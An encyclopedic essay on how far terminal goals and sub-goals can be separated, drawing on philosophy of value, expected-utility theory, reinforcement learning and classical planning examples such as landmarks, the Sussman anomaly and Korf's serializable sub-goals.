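# Terminal Goals and Sub-Goals: How Far They Can Be Separated

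## What terminal goals and sub-goals are

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A sub-goal, or instrumental goal, is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. If a student wants good grades only to get a job, and wants the job only for the salary, then the grades and the job are both sub-goals. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to bring about results, such as a person, a company, a chess program or a robot. Aristotle opens his ethics with the distinction between the two kinds of goal. Researchers now routinely use it in automated planning, reinforcement learning (where programs learn from rewards) and AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend.

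It is less clear how far the two can be separated. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that AI researchers have studied how sub-goals emerge and how to limit them, but have mostly not examined the preliminary question of what a sub-goal is.

The usual argument that there must be terminal goals starts by asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), this chain of reasons has to stop at something whose goodness does not come from anything else. The pragmatist John Dewey disagreed, holding that an end in one context is a means in another. Monroe Beardsley argued that all value is derivative, partly because he thought nobody could ever know that a thing was good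 in itself. The encyclopedia seems right to reply that our not knowing whether anything has such value does not show that nothing has it. People who accept the argument may still differ on where the chain stops. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that a hedonist may stop at happiness and a deontologist at acting according to a moral law.

### Utility and expected utility

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the distinction a mathematical form, starting with the example of a shopping trip. Someone wants chocolate and plans to drive to the supermarket to buy some, so they pocket their car keys. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. They still want chocolate, but they no longer have a reason to drive or carry the keys, so they order a chocolate pizza instead. They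 wanted the keys only while they believed the supermarket had chocolate.

Yudkowsky rejects the definition this suggests, that sub-goals are desirable only on condition of what they lead to and terminal goals are desirable unconditionally. Suppose a man wants to save his sister from pneumonia for its own sake. He would still let her die if her recovery would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Even this wish depends on its consequences, but it would be odd to conclude that he only ever wanted her alive because he expected no black hole.

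His repair is to describe a simple decision system with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. The system scores an action by its expected utility,

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome),

and picks the action with the highest score. If the sister's survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3. The black hole stops being a puzzle, because an outcome now includes everything that happens. "She recovers and the Earth survives" is one outcome, "she recovers and the Earth perishes" is another, and they have different utilities.

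Terminal goals are part of the utility function, which assigns utility to outcomes, while actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but Yudkowsky treats substituting one for the other as what programmers call a type error. His example is a philosopher who claims that a mother helps her son only for the sake of her own happiness. When someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that such a mother must have valued the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. The original claim was about which futures she wanted, but the reply is about what went on in her head as she chose. Every choice has some inner cause of that sort, so identifying one doesn't show which future she was trying to bring about.

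This bare system has no sub-goals, because each action leads straight to an outcome. Sub-goals return once the system represents the steps in between. Suppose some state B tends to lead to C however B comes about. A planner whose goal is C can then save effort by looking first for a B that leads to C, and then for an action that leads to B. The value it gives B is a stored shortcut in this calculation, and the planner should discard it wherever B doesn't lead to C. For example, shoppers value being inside the car because that usually gets them to the supermarket, but they aren't tempted to get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, since the car probably wouldn't get them there afterwards.

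On this account, sub-goals depend on beliefs. If the probabilities change while the utilities stay fixed, the sub-goals change too. For example, a man who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would fight to keep it away from his sister, even though he loved her as much as before. Similarly, two people who disagree about whether a gun ban would reduce crime may share all the relevant terminal goals.

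However, this clean separation is easy to get because the system doesn't limit what may count as part of an outcome. A utility function can assign value to how a result is reached as well as to the result itself, so goals whose means are part of the end will need separate treatment. Yudkowsky also doesn't think that people are built this way. He observes that "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of conviction, although the first is mostly a means to the second.

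### Why "terminal" does not mean "intrinsic"

Alignment writers often use "terminal" and "intrinsic" as synonyms, as the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* (2020) does, but philosophers have had reason to distinguish them. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983), Korsgaard separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. The first concerns whether people value a thing for itself or for the sake of something else. The second concerns whether the thing's value comes from its own nature or from its relations to other things.

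Something can be valued for its own sake because of its relation to other things. Korsgaard's example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which a cook may prize for its own sake because of its role in the kitchen. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which an admirer treasures for itself, but only because Diana owned it. One could object that the admirer really wants a connection with Diana and uses the dress to get it. They reply that a wish for connection may well have caused the admirer's attitude, but that the admirer still doesn't value the dress as something useful.

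They are less satisfied with Korsgaard's own argument, which depends on the "source" of a thing's value. "Source" might mean the features for which people value the thing, or whatever makes those features count. For example, a chess move is legal because of the position on the board, but the players' conventions, which are not part of that position, determine which moves it makes legal. Similarly, a thing could owe its value to human desires and still have that value entirely because of what it is like in itself. This criticism doesn't apply to the dress, because people value it for its relation to a person.

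Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, also finds gaps in the scheme, but for different reasons. Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, not for itself or for its effects, so the division into ends and means doesn't cover his case. Penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone valued it. Langton therefore treats instrumental value as a kind of extrinsic value, and counts it both among the ways things have value and among the ways people value them. How people value a thing can then differ from the value it has, as when a miser loves money for itself or a child loves a worthless teddy bear.

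The part about valuing is the useful part for studying goals. Calling a goal terminal describes how an agent wants something, not whether the thing is worth wanting. Money, for example, is a terminal goal for a miser. Korsgaard also mentions luxurious instruments, which are harder to classify because people value them for their own sakes, but only on condition that they are useful. A cook can want an enamelled pan both for its own sake and for cooking, and might stop prizing it if it no longer cooked. So it seems better to say that the distinction sorts an agent's reasons for wanting things rather than the things themselves.

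### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the distinction, which is the easiest to calculate with. Sutton and Barto (2018) define the terms in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A state is the agent's current situation, including anything about the past that still matters for the future. In each state the agent takes an action, which leads, perhaps by chance, to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either directly or by assigning a probability to each action. Reward is a number measuring how good each step is in itself. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it follows its policy.

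One equation ties the last two together:

v(s) = expected value of [ r + γ × v(s′) ].

Here s is the current state, r is the reward on the next step, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent expects on the next step plus the discounted value it expects the next state to have.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid and loses 1 each time it hits the edge. Any move from square A earns 10 and takes the agent to a square on the bottom row, where it often hits the edge and where the value is −1.3. With γ at 0.9, the value of A is 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its reward. Any move from square B earns 5 and takes the agent to a square where it is less likely to hit the edge, so the value of B is 5.3. With a better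 policy, the values of both squares would change even though the rewards stayed the same.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes terminal and instrumental goals in terms of reward and value. Reward expresses a person's terminal goals, and instrumental goals appear in value. Because the value of a state includes any reward available there, only the value left after subtracting that reward is instrumental.

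### The car keys in numbers

Suppose chocolate is worth 10 in the shopping example, with no discounting. Driving gets it with probability 0.9, but petrol and inconvenience subtract 1, so driving is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. Walking has neither drawback, but the shop may shut first, so the probability is only 0.6 and walking is worth 6. Having car keys raises the expected value from 6 to 8, so the keys are worth 2, although holding them brings no reward.

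Now a delivery service opens that is certain to bring the chocolate and also costs 1. Delivery is worth 9 and is the best plan whether or not the shopper has the keys, so the keys are worth nothing, even though the car still runs and the shopper likes chocolate as much as before.

| What the shopper believes | Best plan with keys | Best plan without keys | Worth of the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shop sells chocolate | 8 (drive) | 6 (walk) | 2 |
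| Delivery is certain and costs 3 | 8 (drive) | 7 (delivery) | 1 |
| Delivery is certain and costs 1 | 9 (delivery) | 9 (delivery) | 0 |
| The shop has no chocolate and nobody delivers | 0 (stay home) | 0 (stay home) | 0 |

The value of a sub-goal therefore depends on the alternatives as well as on what the sub-goal leads to. The values of separate sub-goals also can't simply be added together. In the first row, petrol in the tank and an open road are each worth 2, just as the keys are, because the shopper has to walk if any one of them is missing. These values add up to 6, but a shopper who lost all three would drop only from 8 to 6. With a spare set of keys, the sum is too low instead. Each set is worth 0 because losing one makes no difference, but losing both lowers the value by 2.

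Adding up the values of successive states is also a mistake. At home with the keys, the shopper's position is worth 8. On the road, with the bother of driving already counted, it is worth 9, and in front of a full shelf it is worth 10. These add up to 27, although the trip can yield only one purchase worth 10, because each figure counts the same chocolate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that if A is good because of B, and B because of C, and so on down to Z, then only Z adds anything to the value in the world. The bother of driving does belong in the total, because it is bad in itself.

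### Four questions about separation

The question of whether terminal goals and sub-goals can be separated can mean any of four things. One is whether there is a clear definition of what makes a goal terminal or instrumental. There is for an agent with an explicit utility function, at least as long as no step toward a goal counts as part of achieving it. Whatever the function scores is terminal, and everything else is valuable only to the extent that it makes higher-scoring outcomes more likely.

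Even when terminal goals and sub-goals are clearly defined, whether an agent can pursue a sub-goal without considering the rest of its plan depends on how the steps affect one another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, imagine a baker who cares only about making one chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa powder. The cake is clearly the terminal goal and getting cocoa is clearly a sub-goal, but a baker who smashes the eggs while rushing to the supermarket has got the cocoa and made the cake harder to bake.

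Whoever designs a machine's reward has to find out which of people's goals are terminal, and behaviour may not reveal this. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them only for her health. In the second case, an assistant that mistakes eating vegetables for her terminal goal will cook more of them when it should have looked for a healthier ice cream. Chess is much easier in this respect, since the designer can reward only winning, as Sutton and Barto recommend. The terminal goal is therefore easy to separate from sub-goals when designing the reward, but hard to separate during play, when a program can hardly pursue the capture of a piece independently of winning.

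Even a mind that keeps its ends and means perfectly distinct at every moment could, over the years, come to want for its own sake something it first wanted as a means. The *Terminal Value* entry suggests that something similar happened to the human species, since friendship, curiosity and social status helped our ancestors leave descendants, and people now want these things whether or not they lead to descendants. It also concedes that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. A person can test whether she wants a job for its own sake by asking whether she would still want it if it paid nothing. Yudkowsky thinks such questions often work, though he calls this kind of inquiry "cognitive archaeology" and warns that it is prone to error.

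## Whether a terminal goal contains its sub-goals

A terminal goal is easy to tell from a sub-goal as long as no step toward the goal counts as part of achieving it. But people often talk as if a goal did contain its steps, saying that practice is part of learning the piano, or that there can be no fair trial without a hearing. They may mean only that the goal can't be reached without the step, in which case the step is still an ordinary sub-goal. They may also mean that the step is part of achieving the goal, or that the goal is too vague to guide anyone until somebody decides what would count as achieving it. The line is harder to draw when the step is part of the achievement or helps settle what the goal is.

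### Steps that every plan must pass through

Researchers in automated planning have an exact term for an unavoidable step. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011), in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, call a fact a landmark if it is true at some point in every plan that solves the task. They describe a state of the world as a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, a list of facts that it adds and a list of facts that it deletes. A task consists of the available actions, the set I of facts that hold at the start, and the set G of facts that the agent has to bring about. A plan solves the task if every fact in G holds after its last action:

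G ⊆ Result(I, plan).

A fact L is a landmark if every such plan has some moment, from the start to the last action, at which L holds.

In their toy-block example, D sits on C, and the goal is to have C on A and B on D. The planner can't put C on A without first holding C, and it can't pick C up while D is on top. "Nothing is on C" is therefore a landmark, although it isn't stated in the goal.

C has to be clear only so that it can be moved onto A. After that, the planner may put D back on C and then put B on D. C isn't clear in the resulting tower, yet the goal holds in full. The definition even makes every fact that holds at the start a landmark, since it is true at the first moment of every plan. "D is on C" is therefore a landmark of this task, although the planner has to undo it. If a goal is impossible, every fact is a landmark, because there is no successful plan to be a counterexample.

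Landmarks also change with circumstances while the goal stays the same. In the example, D must be clear before C can first become clear, because D is the block on top. If A were on top instead, A would have to be clear. And if the planner gained a new action, such as sliding C out from under D, "nothing is on C" might no longer be a landmark.

A fact that doesn't hold at the start is a landmark if forbidding it leaves the task with no solution. Hoffmann and colleagues prove that deciding this is PSPACE-complete, as hard in general as planning itself, so their program looks for landmarks by approximation. They gave the landmarks it found to existing planners as intermediate targets in eight domains. Two versions of the planner FF became faster in all eight, sometimes dramatically, and a planner called LPG became faster in about half. The landmarks helped by shortening the search, though the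 plans usually came out slightly longer.

*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) applies the same idea to conditions instead of single facts, and a condition can take the form "A or B". Someone who can get to Oxford only by car or by train needs either petrol or a rail ticket, but neither one in particular. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes reasons for action in much the same way. He says that a person with good reason to be in Oxford has reason to carry out any one of the plans that would get him there, but only one. Once he has taken the train, he no longer has that reason to fill the tank.

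### Steps that are part of the achievement

Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon, and after two kilometres she takes a taxi to the finish line. She hasn't finished a marathon. Finishing one consists in running the distance, so she can't replace the running with something faster. Her shoes, alarm clock and months of training, by contrast, only help her finish. She may be unable to finish without the training, but if she did, she would still have finished a marathon.

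The distinction goes back to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about "things toward the end". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two meanings in the phrase. The first is anything that helps cause a specific and settled end, as a cloak keeps someone warm or a drug relieves pain. The second is a constituent of the end, something whose existence "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the ...".

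Aristotle thought that people's choices reveal their character better than their actions do. If choosing only meant finding means to an end already settled, people's choices would mostly reveal how clever they were. Wiggins infers from this that choice must also cover how people conceive of the end, so that a self-indulgent man's choices show his mistaken idea of what to live for.

Raz similarly distinguishes constituent acts from what he calls facilitating steps. Before he can travel to Oxford, he has to stop writing, get out of his chair and put on his shoes, but none of these steps is part of going to Oxford. By contrast, when he turns on the light by flicking the switch, the flick is a constituent of turning it on. Raz adds that the flick is a constituent only of that particular act, not of turning on lights in general.

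The qualification matters because a step can be part of how someone achieved a goal without being part of the goal. Our runner may have kept to the left side of the road, but she would also have finished if she had kept to the right. A goal contains only what every way of achieving it must include, whatever actions are available. This also distinguishes constituents from landmarks, which a new invention can remove by opening another route. A flying car would let our runner reach the finish line without running, but she would not have run a marathon.

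Being part of something good differs from being wanted for its own sake. The encyclopedia entry *Value and Valuation* uses the term "contributory value" for what an experience adds to a whole it belongs to. A stick of wood is useful for making a violin, and the violin is a means to good music. Hearing the music may be good for its own sake, and may also have contributory value as part of a good evening.

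However, only some goals have parts that are worth having without the rest. Someone who has dinner but misses the concert has still had some of a good evening, and could want the dinner for its own sake. A runner who cares only about finishing a marathon gets nothing she wanted if she stops after 41 kilometres. She wants the thirtieth kilometre only as part of the run, so it isn't one of her terminal goals. But because it is part of the run and not a cause of it, it would be a mistake to look for an easier substitute.

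### Goals that are still too vague to pursue

The rules of athletics define what counts as finishing a marathon, but most goals have no such rules. Suppose a town council wants a good library. Before it can compare plans, it has to decide what a good library would be. It might decide on one that opens in the evenings and has a room where children can read aloud. Evening opening may then be part of what the council means by "good", rather than something that makes the library good in some further respect.

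Henry Richardson calls this relation between a vaguer end and a more definite one "specification." *Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994) presents it as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to reasoning from ends to means. Richardson argues that the ends people start from don't have to be strict universal principles that cover every possible act, so people can make them more definite as the situation requires.

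One worry is that the council could specify its goal in any way it liked. Richardson admits that people may deliberate about their ends without doing so rationally. His Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), proposes that people should specify an end in the way that best fits all their other ends, using a trained perception of the situation to notice which of those ends are at stake. The dissertation applies this standard even to ultimate ends, which people value solely for their own sake. If the council also wants to help people who work during the day, opening in the evening fits better than building a marble entrance hall. Fit may not always settle the choice, though. A children's room and a local history archive might suit the council's other aims equally well, and then it will just have to choose.

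In Yudkowsky's simple decision system, the goal never needs further specification because every outcome has a number from the start. Likewise, a planner that works with blocks can't begin until someone has listed the facts in G. The council may sometimes be discovering complete preferences it had all along, as when a councillor sees two designs and knows at once which she had in mind. But if she might have settled just as firmly on the other design after visiting a different library last summer, it is hard to believe that she had a hidden preference to discover. It seems that a utility function can represent the goal after people have specified it, but not the work of specifying it.

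The results of this work are also easier to give up than the parts of a marathon. If nobody comes in the evenings, the council may go back to daytime hours and still want a good library. An observer might then conclude that evening opening was only ever a means of attracting readers. That could be right, or the council could have changed its mind about what a good library is, and the decision to close at five would look the same either way.

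### Scoring the result or the route

The same questions arise when someone writes a utility function. Let a history h be everything that happens from start to finish:

h = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, aₙ, sₙ),

where each s is a state and each a is an action. A utility function over final states looks only at the last entry, so that U(h) = u(sₙ). The blocks task is of this type: u is 1 if every fact in G holds at the end and 0 otherwise. The planner is free to take any route, because all successful plans score the same. A utility function over whole histories can give two plans different scores even if they end in exactly the same state.

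For the marathon, suppose that the state records only where the runner is. Three scoring rules then rank her options quite differently.

| What the runner does | 1 point for ending at the finish line | 1 point for running all 42 km to the finish line | 1 point for each km on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all 42 km | 1 | 1 | 42 |
| Runs 30 km, then takes a taxi to the finish | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Takes a taxi from the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
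| Runs 41 km and stops | 0 | 0 | 41 |

A rule that looks only at a runner's final position gives the same score to running a marathon and taking a taxi to the finish. Scoring the complete run fits the goal of finishing a marathon. Awarding points per kilometre also takes the route into account, and the points add up step by step like rewards in reinforcement learning. But stopping at 41 kilometres then scores almost as well as finishing, which would suit someone who runs for exercise. A goal that depends on the route therefore also has to specify how the parts of the route combine.

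The contrast between final states and histories depends on what a state records. Suppose the designer adds to the state the fact "has come the whole way on foot", which is true at the start and becomes permanently false on getting into a vehicle. A utility function over final states can now require both this fact and arrival at the finish line, giving the same scores as the rule for the complete run. If states record the entire past, any utility function over histories can be rewritten as one over final states. It is therefore more informative to ask which facts about the past the score needs. If the score counts only a step's effects and needs no record of the step itself, the goal doesn't contain that step.

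The reverse doesn't hold. When the shopper drives to get chocolate, the score depends on the route, but the bother of driving isn't part of getting chocolate.

One can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour by assigning 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other. By that standard, every step an agent took would be part of its goal, including its mistakes. To show that a goal really contains a step, one needs to know what the agent would have chosen if offered another way.

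### The substitution test

One way to tell whether a step is part of a terminal goal or only a means to it is to ask whether the agent would lose anything it wanted for its own sake if the goal came about without that step and everything else stayed the same. A baker who needs cocoa for a cake, and cares only about the cake, loses nothing if a neighbour brings some. But a runner who wants to run the whole of a race doesn't get what she wanted if a taxi takes her even ten kilometres of the way.

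The substitution test differs from the landmark test, in which we forbid a step and check whether the agent can still reach the goal. In the substitution test, we suppose that the agent has reached the goal without the step, even if no real plan could achieve that. Breathing passes the landmark test because no one can finish a marathon without it. But a runner who somehow didn't need to breathe would lose nothing by not breathing.

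Dewey made a similar suggestion in *Educational Values*, a chapter on how to compare school subjects. A man may enjoy talking with friends, hearing a symphony, reading a book or earning money. Dewey thought each has intrinsic value at the time because it serves an end "which cannot be supplied by a substitute". But if the man has to give up one to have another, he compares them as means to some further end. To apply the substitution test, we therefore need to specify what the substitute should replace. Another pleasant evening might replace what the symphony would have added to the man's week, but not the experience of hearing it.

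Some cases remain unclear even then. "She finished the marathon without running it" contradicts itself, so nobody can imagine it and check what is missing. The tester has to describe the goal as something she could get without running, such as a medal or money for a hospital. A runner who entered only to raise money would be delighted if her sponsors paid without making her run. But the choice of description can already assume the answer, so it helps to offer several substitutes in turn. If she would turn down both a medal sent by post and early payment from her sponsors, it becomes more likely that she wants the run itself.

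The test may also reveal a loss without showing whether the sub-goal is part of the terminal goal or a separate terminal goal. Suppose a man who loves cooking makes dinner for his friends, and would be disappointed if a restaurant delivered it instead. He may have two terminal goals, to feed his friends and to cook, and making dinner serves both. In that case, he could accept the delivery and make up for the loss by cooking something for himself on Sunday. But if he wanted to give his friends a meal he had made, cooking on Sunday wouldn't make up for it. The answer can also change over time, since people sometimes come to want something for its own sake that they first wanted only as a means.

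The test also requires that everything else stay the same. Imagine a pill that teaches someone French overnight and spares him two years of evening classes. He might have made friends there, but they would have been an effect of the classes, not part of knowing French. The tester can imagine that he has the friends anyway, so he loses nothing by taking the pill. It is harder to do this with his pride in having learned French by his own effort. He could feel proud after taking the pill, but he would be mistaken about what he had done. If he wants to have made the effort, and not only to feel proud, then the effort is part of something he wants, though that may be "learning French by myself" rather than "knowing French".

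The test may reveal nothing about a goal that nobody has yet specified. If the council members are asked whether their library would still be good if it sent books by post and never opened its doors, they may have no view. If the question leads them to form one, the test has helped to settle the goal, and their answer isn't evidence of what the goal was before.

### Dewey's case against separating means from ends

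Dewey thought that all serious deliberation is like this, and that nobody can properly appraise an end apart from the means it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains his view with a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. At first her end seems fixed, and she wonders only how to get across. Then she finds that the one log long enough to bridge the ditch is narrow at the end. She has bad balance and could be seriously hurt, so the lake seems less attractive. A hungry-looking bear on the far side would give her another reason not to cross. Dewey concludes that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before considering the drawbacks of the means and the consequences of success.

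In *Means and Ends* (1938), Dewey also separates the end a person has in mind from the outcome that actually follows. He observes that a builder's idea of a house guides the building of the actual house, so the idea is itself a means. He also discusses people who defended Stalin's purges as necessary to preserve a socialist regime. He thinks the saying that the end justifies the means got its bad name because people justified their actions by the end they professed, perhaps quite sincerely, rather than by the actual outcome.

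Dewey's best-known example, in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), comes from Charles Lamb's *A Dissertation Upon Roast Pig*, a comic tale about the origins of cooking. A swineherd's son accidentally burns down the family cottage and discovers how good roast pig tastes. His father is horrified until he tries some, and after that the fires become more frequent. Dewey argues that burning down a house for dinner is absurd only when one considers the means. If ends had their value quite independently of means, there would be nothing absurd about it, since the people wanted roast pork and got it.

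The philosopher Bruce Nissen replied in 1977 that Dewey confuses a goal with the plan to achieve it. The pig story seems to support Nissen. Suppose roast pork is worth 5, a house is worth 100 and an hour of tending an oven is worth −1. Burning the house gives 5 − 100 = −95, while using the oven gives 5 − 1 = 4. Burning the house is absurd because the family also wants somewhere to live. The pork is worth 5 in both plans, so the comparison doesn't show that its value depends on how they cook it.

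Nissen also objects that Dewey fails to show that the relation between means and ends is symmetrical. If the lake dried up, the log would be of no use to the walker, but if the log broke, the lake would be just as pleasant, only out of reach. Raz gives a similar example. Suppose he has a reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today, but a strike has grounded all flights. He no longer has any reason to buy a ticket, although he still has a reason to visit her. Likewise, the risk of falling off the log can be a good reason not to go to the lake without making the lake less worth visiting.

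Nissen also objects that Dewey doesn't account for means that never become part of their end. Dewey's view fits bricks, which end up in the house, much better than scaffolding, which is taken away. Nissen thinks the view comes close to the utopian idea that means must resemble their ends, and scaffolding is enough to refute that idea. A weaker claim about Dewey's political example is easier to defend. Purges leave behind dead and frightened people, who are part of the resulting society whether or not its leaders had them in mind, so even someone who judges only by the final state has to count them.

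Nissen also argues that Dewey does not show that people always prize the means as much as the end. Dewey's measure was behavioural. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, quotes him as saying that the value people attach to an end shows in the care they devote to the means, not in how precious they say the end is. This is a reasonable check on someone who claims to care about his health but never goes to the doctor. It can mislead as a measure of value, because people take little trouble over means that are reliable and easy to get. For example, hardly anyone devotes much care to getting air unless it is in short supply.

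Nissen's broadest objection is that Dewey never invalidates the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value. McDonald would probably answer that Dewey didn't need to, because he reads Dewey as accepting that people enjoy some experiences for their own sake and rejecting only fixed ends that stand outside all practical situations. McDonald also says that Beardsley misread Dewey as having no notion of intrinsic value. Dewey was right that an end in one context can be a means in another, but that doesn't make the difference between means and ends a matter of timing. A family may enjoy a long dinner at six and fill the car with petrol at eight, and they still wanted the dinner for its own sake even though it came first.

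Dewey's position is strongest where people are still working out what they want. The encyclopedia describes a man who usually buys cheap, durable suits and now needs one for job interviews. Dewey argues that the man can't just apply his old priorities and has to decide again how much style and price matter. Much of this is ordinary means-end reasoning, since a stylish suit may help him get the job. But the man also expects to care more about style once he earns more, so he has to decide whether to dress for his present taste or his future one. His existing goals may not settle that. Comparing suits can then help him form an end as well as pursue one, much as the council learns what it wants from a library by looking at designs.

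Dewey is also right that nobody should decide to pursue an end before considering the means, because the means may require giving up more than the end is worth. But this point is about which plan to choose, and it holds even if the end is completely definite. A planner that has to put C on A, or a runner who wants to finish a marathon, may give up after finding out what it would take and still have the same goal.

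## When sub-goals can be pursued one at a time

Even a planner with a completely definite goal has to divide up the work. The simplest way is to finish one sub-goal before starting the next. This works for a runner who has to buy shoes and book a hotel before her marathon, because neither errand can interfere with the other. According to a Northeastern University course assignment, most planning programs of the early 1970s split the goal into sub-goals, planned each one independently and joined the plans end to end. Gerald Sussman then pointed out that this method fails on a problem with only three blocks.

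### The Sussman anomaly

Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner moves one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it.

If the planner starts by getting A onto B, it moves C to the table and then puts A on B. But B still has to go onto C, and the planner can't move B while A is on top, so it has to take A off again.

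Starting with B on C takes only one move, because both blocks are clear. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a pile of three. The planner can't move A without taking B off C, which undoes the sub-goal it has just achieved.

| What the planner finishes first | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A on B | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C, straight away | B onto C, B to table, C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
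| B on C, after moving C to the table | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The three-move plan starts on one sub-goal by clearing A, then achieves the other sub-goal before finishing the first. In *Tutorial 4*, Bundy and Zimmer write out the plans as actions of a robot hand. To get A onto B, the hand unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. To get B onto C, it picks up B and stacks it on C. The successful plan carries out the first two actions of the four-action plan, then the whole two-action plan, then the remaining two actions. It uses the same actions as the two separate plans, which fail only because they are joined end to end. Bundy and Zimmer add that STRIPS, an early planning program, can't find interleaved plans like this one.

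Tate (1975) put the three-block problem in a larger family that includes swapping the values of two computer registers. Suppose register X holds 1, register Y holds 2, and the computer can only copy one register into another. Copying Y into X completes half of the swap but overwrites the only 1, which further copying can't restore. The computer has to save the 1 in a spare register first, although this achieves neither half of the swap. In both problems, the planner has to prepare for the later sub-goal before it finishes the earlier one.

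### Korf's classes of sub-goals

The standard classification of sub-goals comes from the computer scientist Richard Korf. In *Macro-Operators* (1985), he calls a set of sub-goals serializable if a planner can satisfy them in some order without violating any it has already satisfied. For example, someone who wants a painted floor and a furnished room should paint first, because otherwise the furniture has to come out again. If no such order exists, the sub-goals are nonserializable. Korf's taxonomy also includes independent sub-goals, which *Regression Planning Networks* (2019) describes as those that an agent can complete in any order. That paper, which is about a planner that learns, adds a mixed case in which the agent has to complete some sub-goals together, as a block, such as having a pan on the stove and having it hot. The agent can still complete the blocks one at a time.

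Korf's main example of nonserializable sub-goals is Rubik's Cube. The goal divides naturally into putting each small cube in the correct position and orientation. But a solver who has placed some of the cubes generally has to move them again to place the others. Korf observes that all the published solutions undo earlier sub-goals, at least temporarily.

Brute-force search would take too long to be a practical alternative. The ordinary Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ states, and Korf calculates that a computer making a million twists per second would need 700,000 years on average to solve it this way.

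To test whether the number of sub-goals achieved shows roughly how close the cube is to being solved, Korf worked through all 3,674,160 states of a smaller cube, with two small cubes along each edge, and recorded each state's distance from the solution. The average was 8.76 moves and the maximum was 11. Korf then tried four ways of scoring progress, one of which counted the small cubes that were already correct. None of the scores was a useful guide to the distance, and states that looked nearly solved were further from the solution than the average state.

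Korf's remedy was to store useful sequences of moves, which he calls macros. A macro may undo sub-goals already achieved, but by its last move it has restored them all and achieved one more. A program that chooses whole macros instead of single twists can therefore work through the sub-goals in order. This takes much less memory than storing a solution for every state. If a puzzle has three sub-goals and each can start out in ten different ways, thirty macros cover all thousand combinations. The solutions are longer, but at most the length of the shortest solution multiplied by the number of sub-goals.

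Whether sub-goals are serializable depends on how the goal is divided. Korf notes that any goal is trivially serializable if it counts as its own single sub-goal. The series "get one move closer to the solution", "get another move closer" and so on is also serializable. But it doesn't help with Rubik's Cube, because nobody can tell which twist brings the solution closer without the kind of search that the sub-goals were meant to avoid. To be useful, a sub-goal must be one the planner can recognise on reaching it.

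Korf makes a similar point about the Sussman anomaly, which he attributes to the choice of sub-goals rather than to the blocks themselves. If the sub-goals also include "C on the table", a planner can build the tower from the bottom up, putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, without undoing anything.

Even with the original list, it isn't obvious which class the three-block problem belongs to. The three-move plan puts B on C, then A on B, and keeps both in place, so in that sense the sub-goals have a workable order. But a planner that follows this order can still go wrong by putting B on C while C is on A. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) restates Korf's definition to require that the planner can always continue without violating an earlier sub-goal, and the order fails this stricter standard.

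*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (2023) defines a property that this tower problem lacks. Roughly, a sequence of conditions is optimally serializable if every best plan for the conditions so far can be extended into a best plan that also achieves the next one. The best plan for B on C alone takes one move and the best plan for A on B alone takes two, but neither can be extended into the three-move plan for the whole tower. The planner therefore has to accept a worse plan for one sub-goal, taking two moves to put B on C when one would do.

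### Plans that leave room for other plans

The same sub-goals can also be easy for one planner and hard for another. Imagine a rocket that can fly to the moon only once and has to deliver two packages. A plan for one package is to load it, fly and unload it. A planner that can only add steps to the end of this plan cannot deliver the other package, which is still on Earth. But a planner that has recorded only that loading comes before flying and flying before unloading can insert the loading of the other package before the flight. Planners that put off decisions about order like this are called partial-order planners. They can handle the three blocks similarly, by fitting the steps for putting B on C between clearing A and picking A up.

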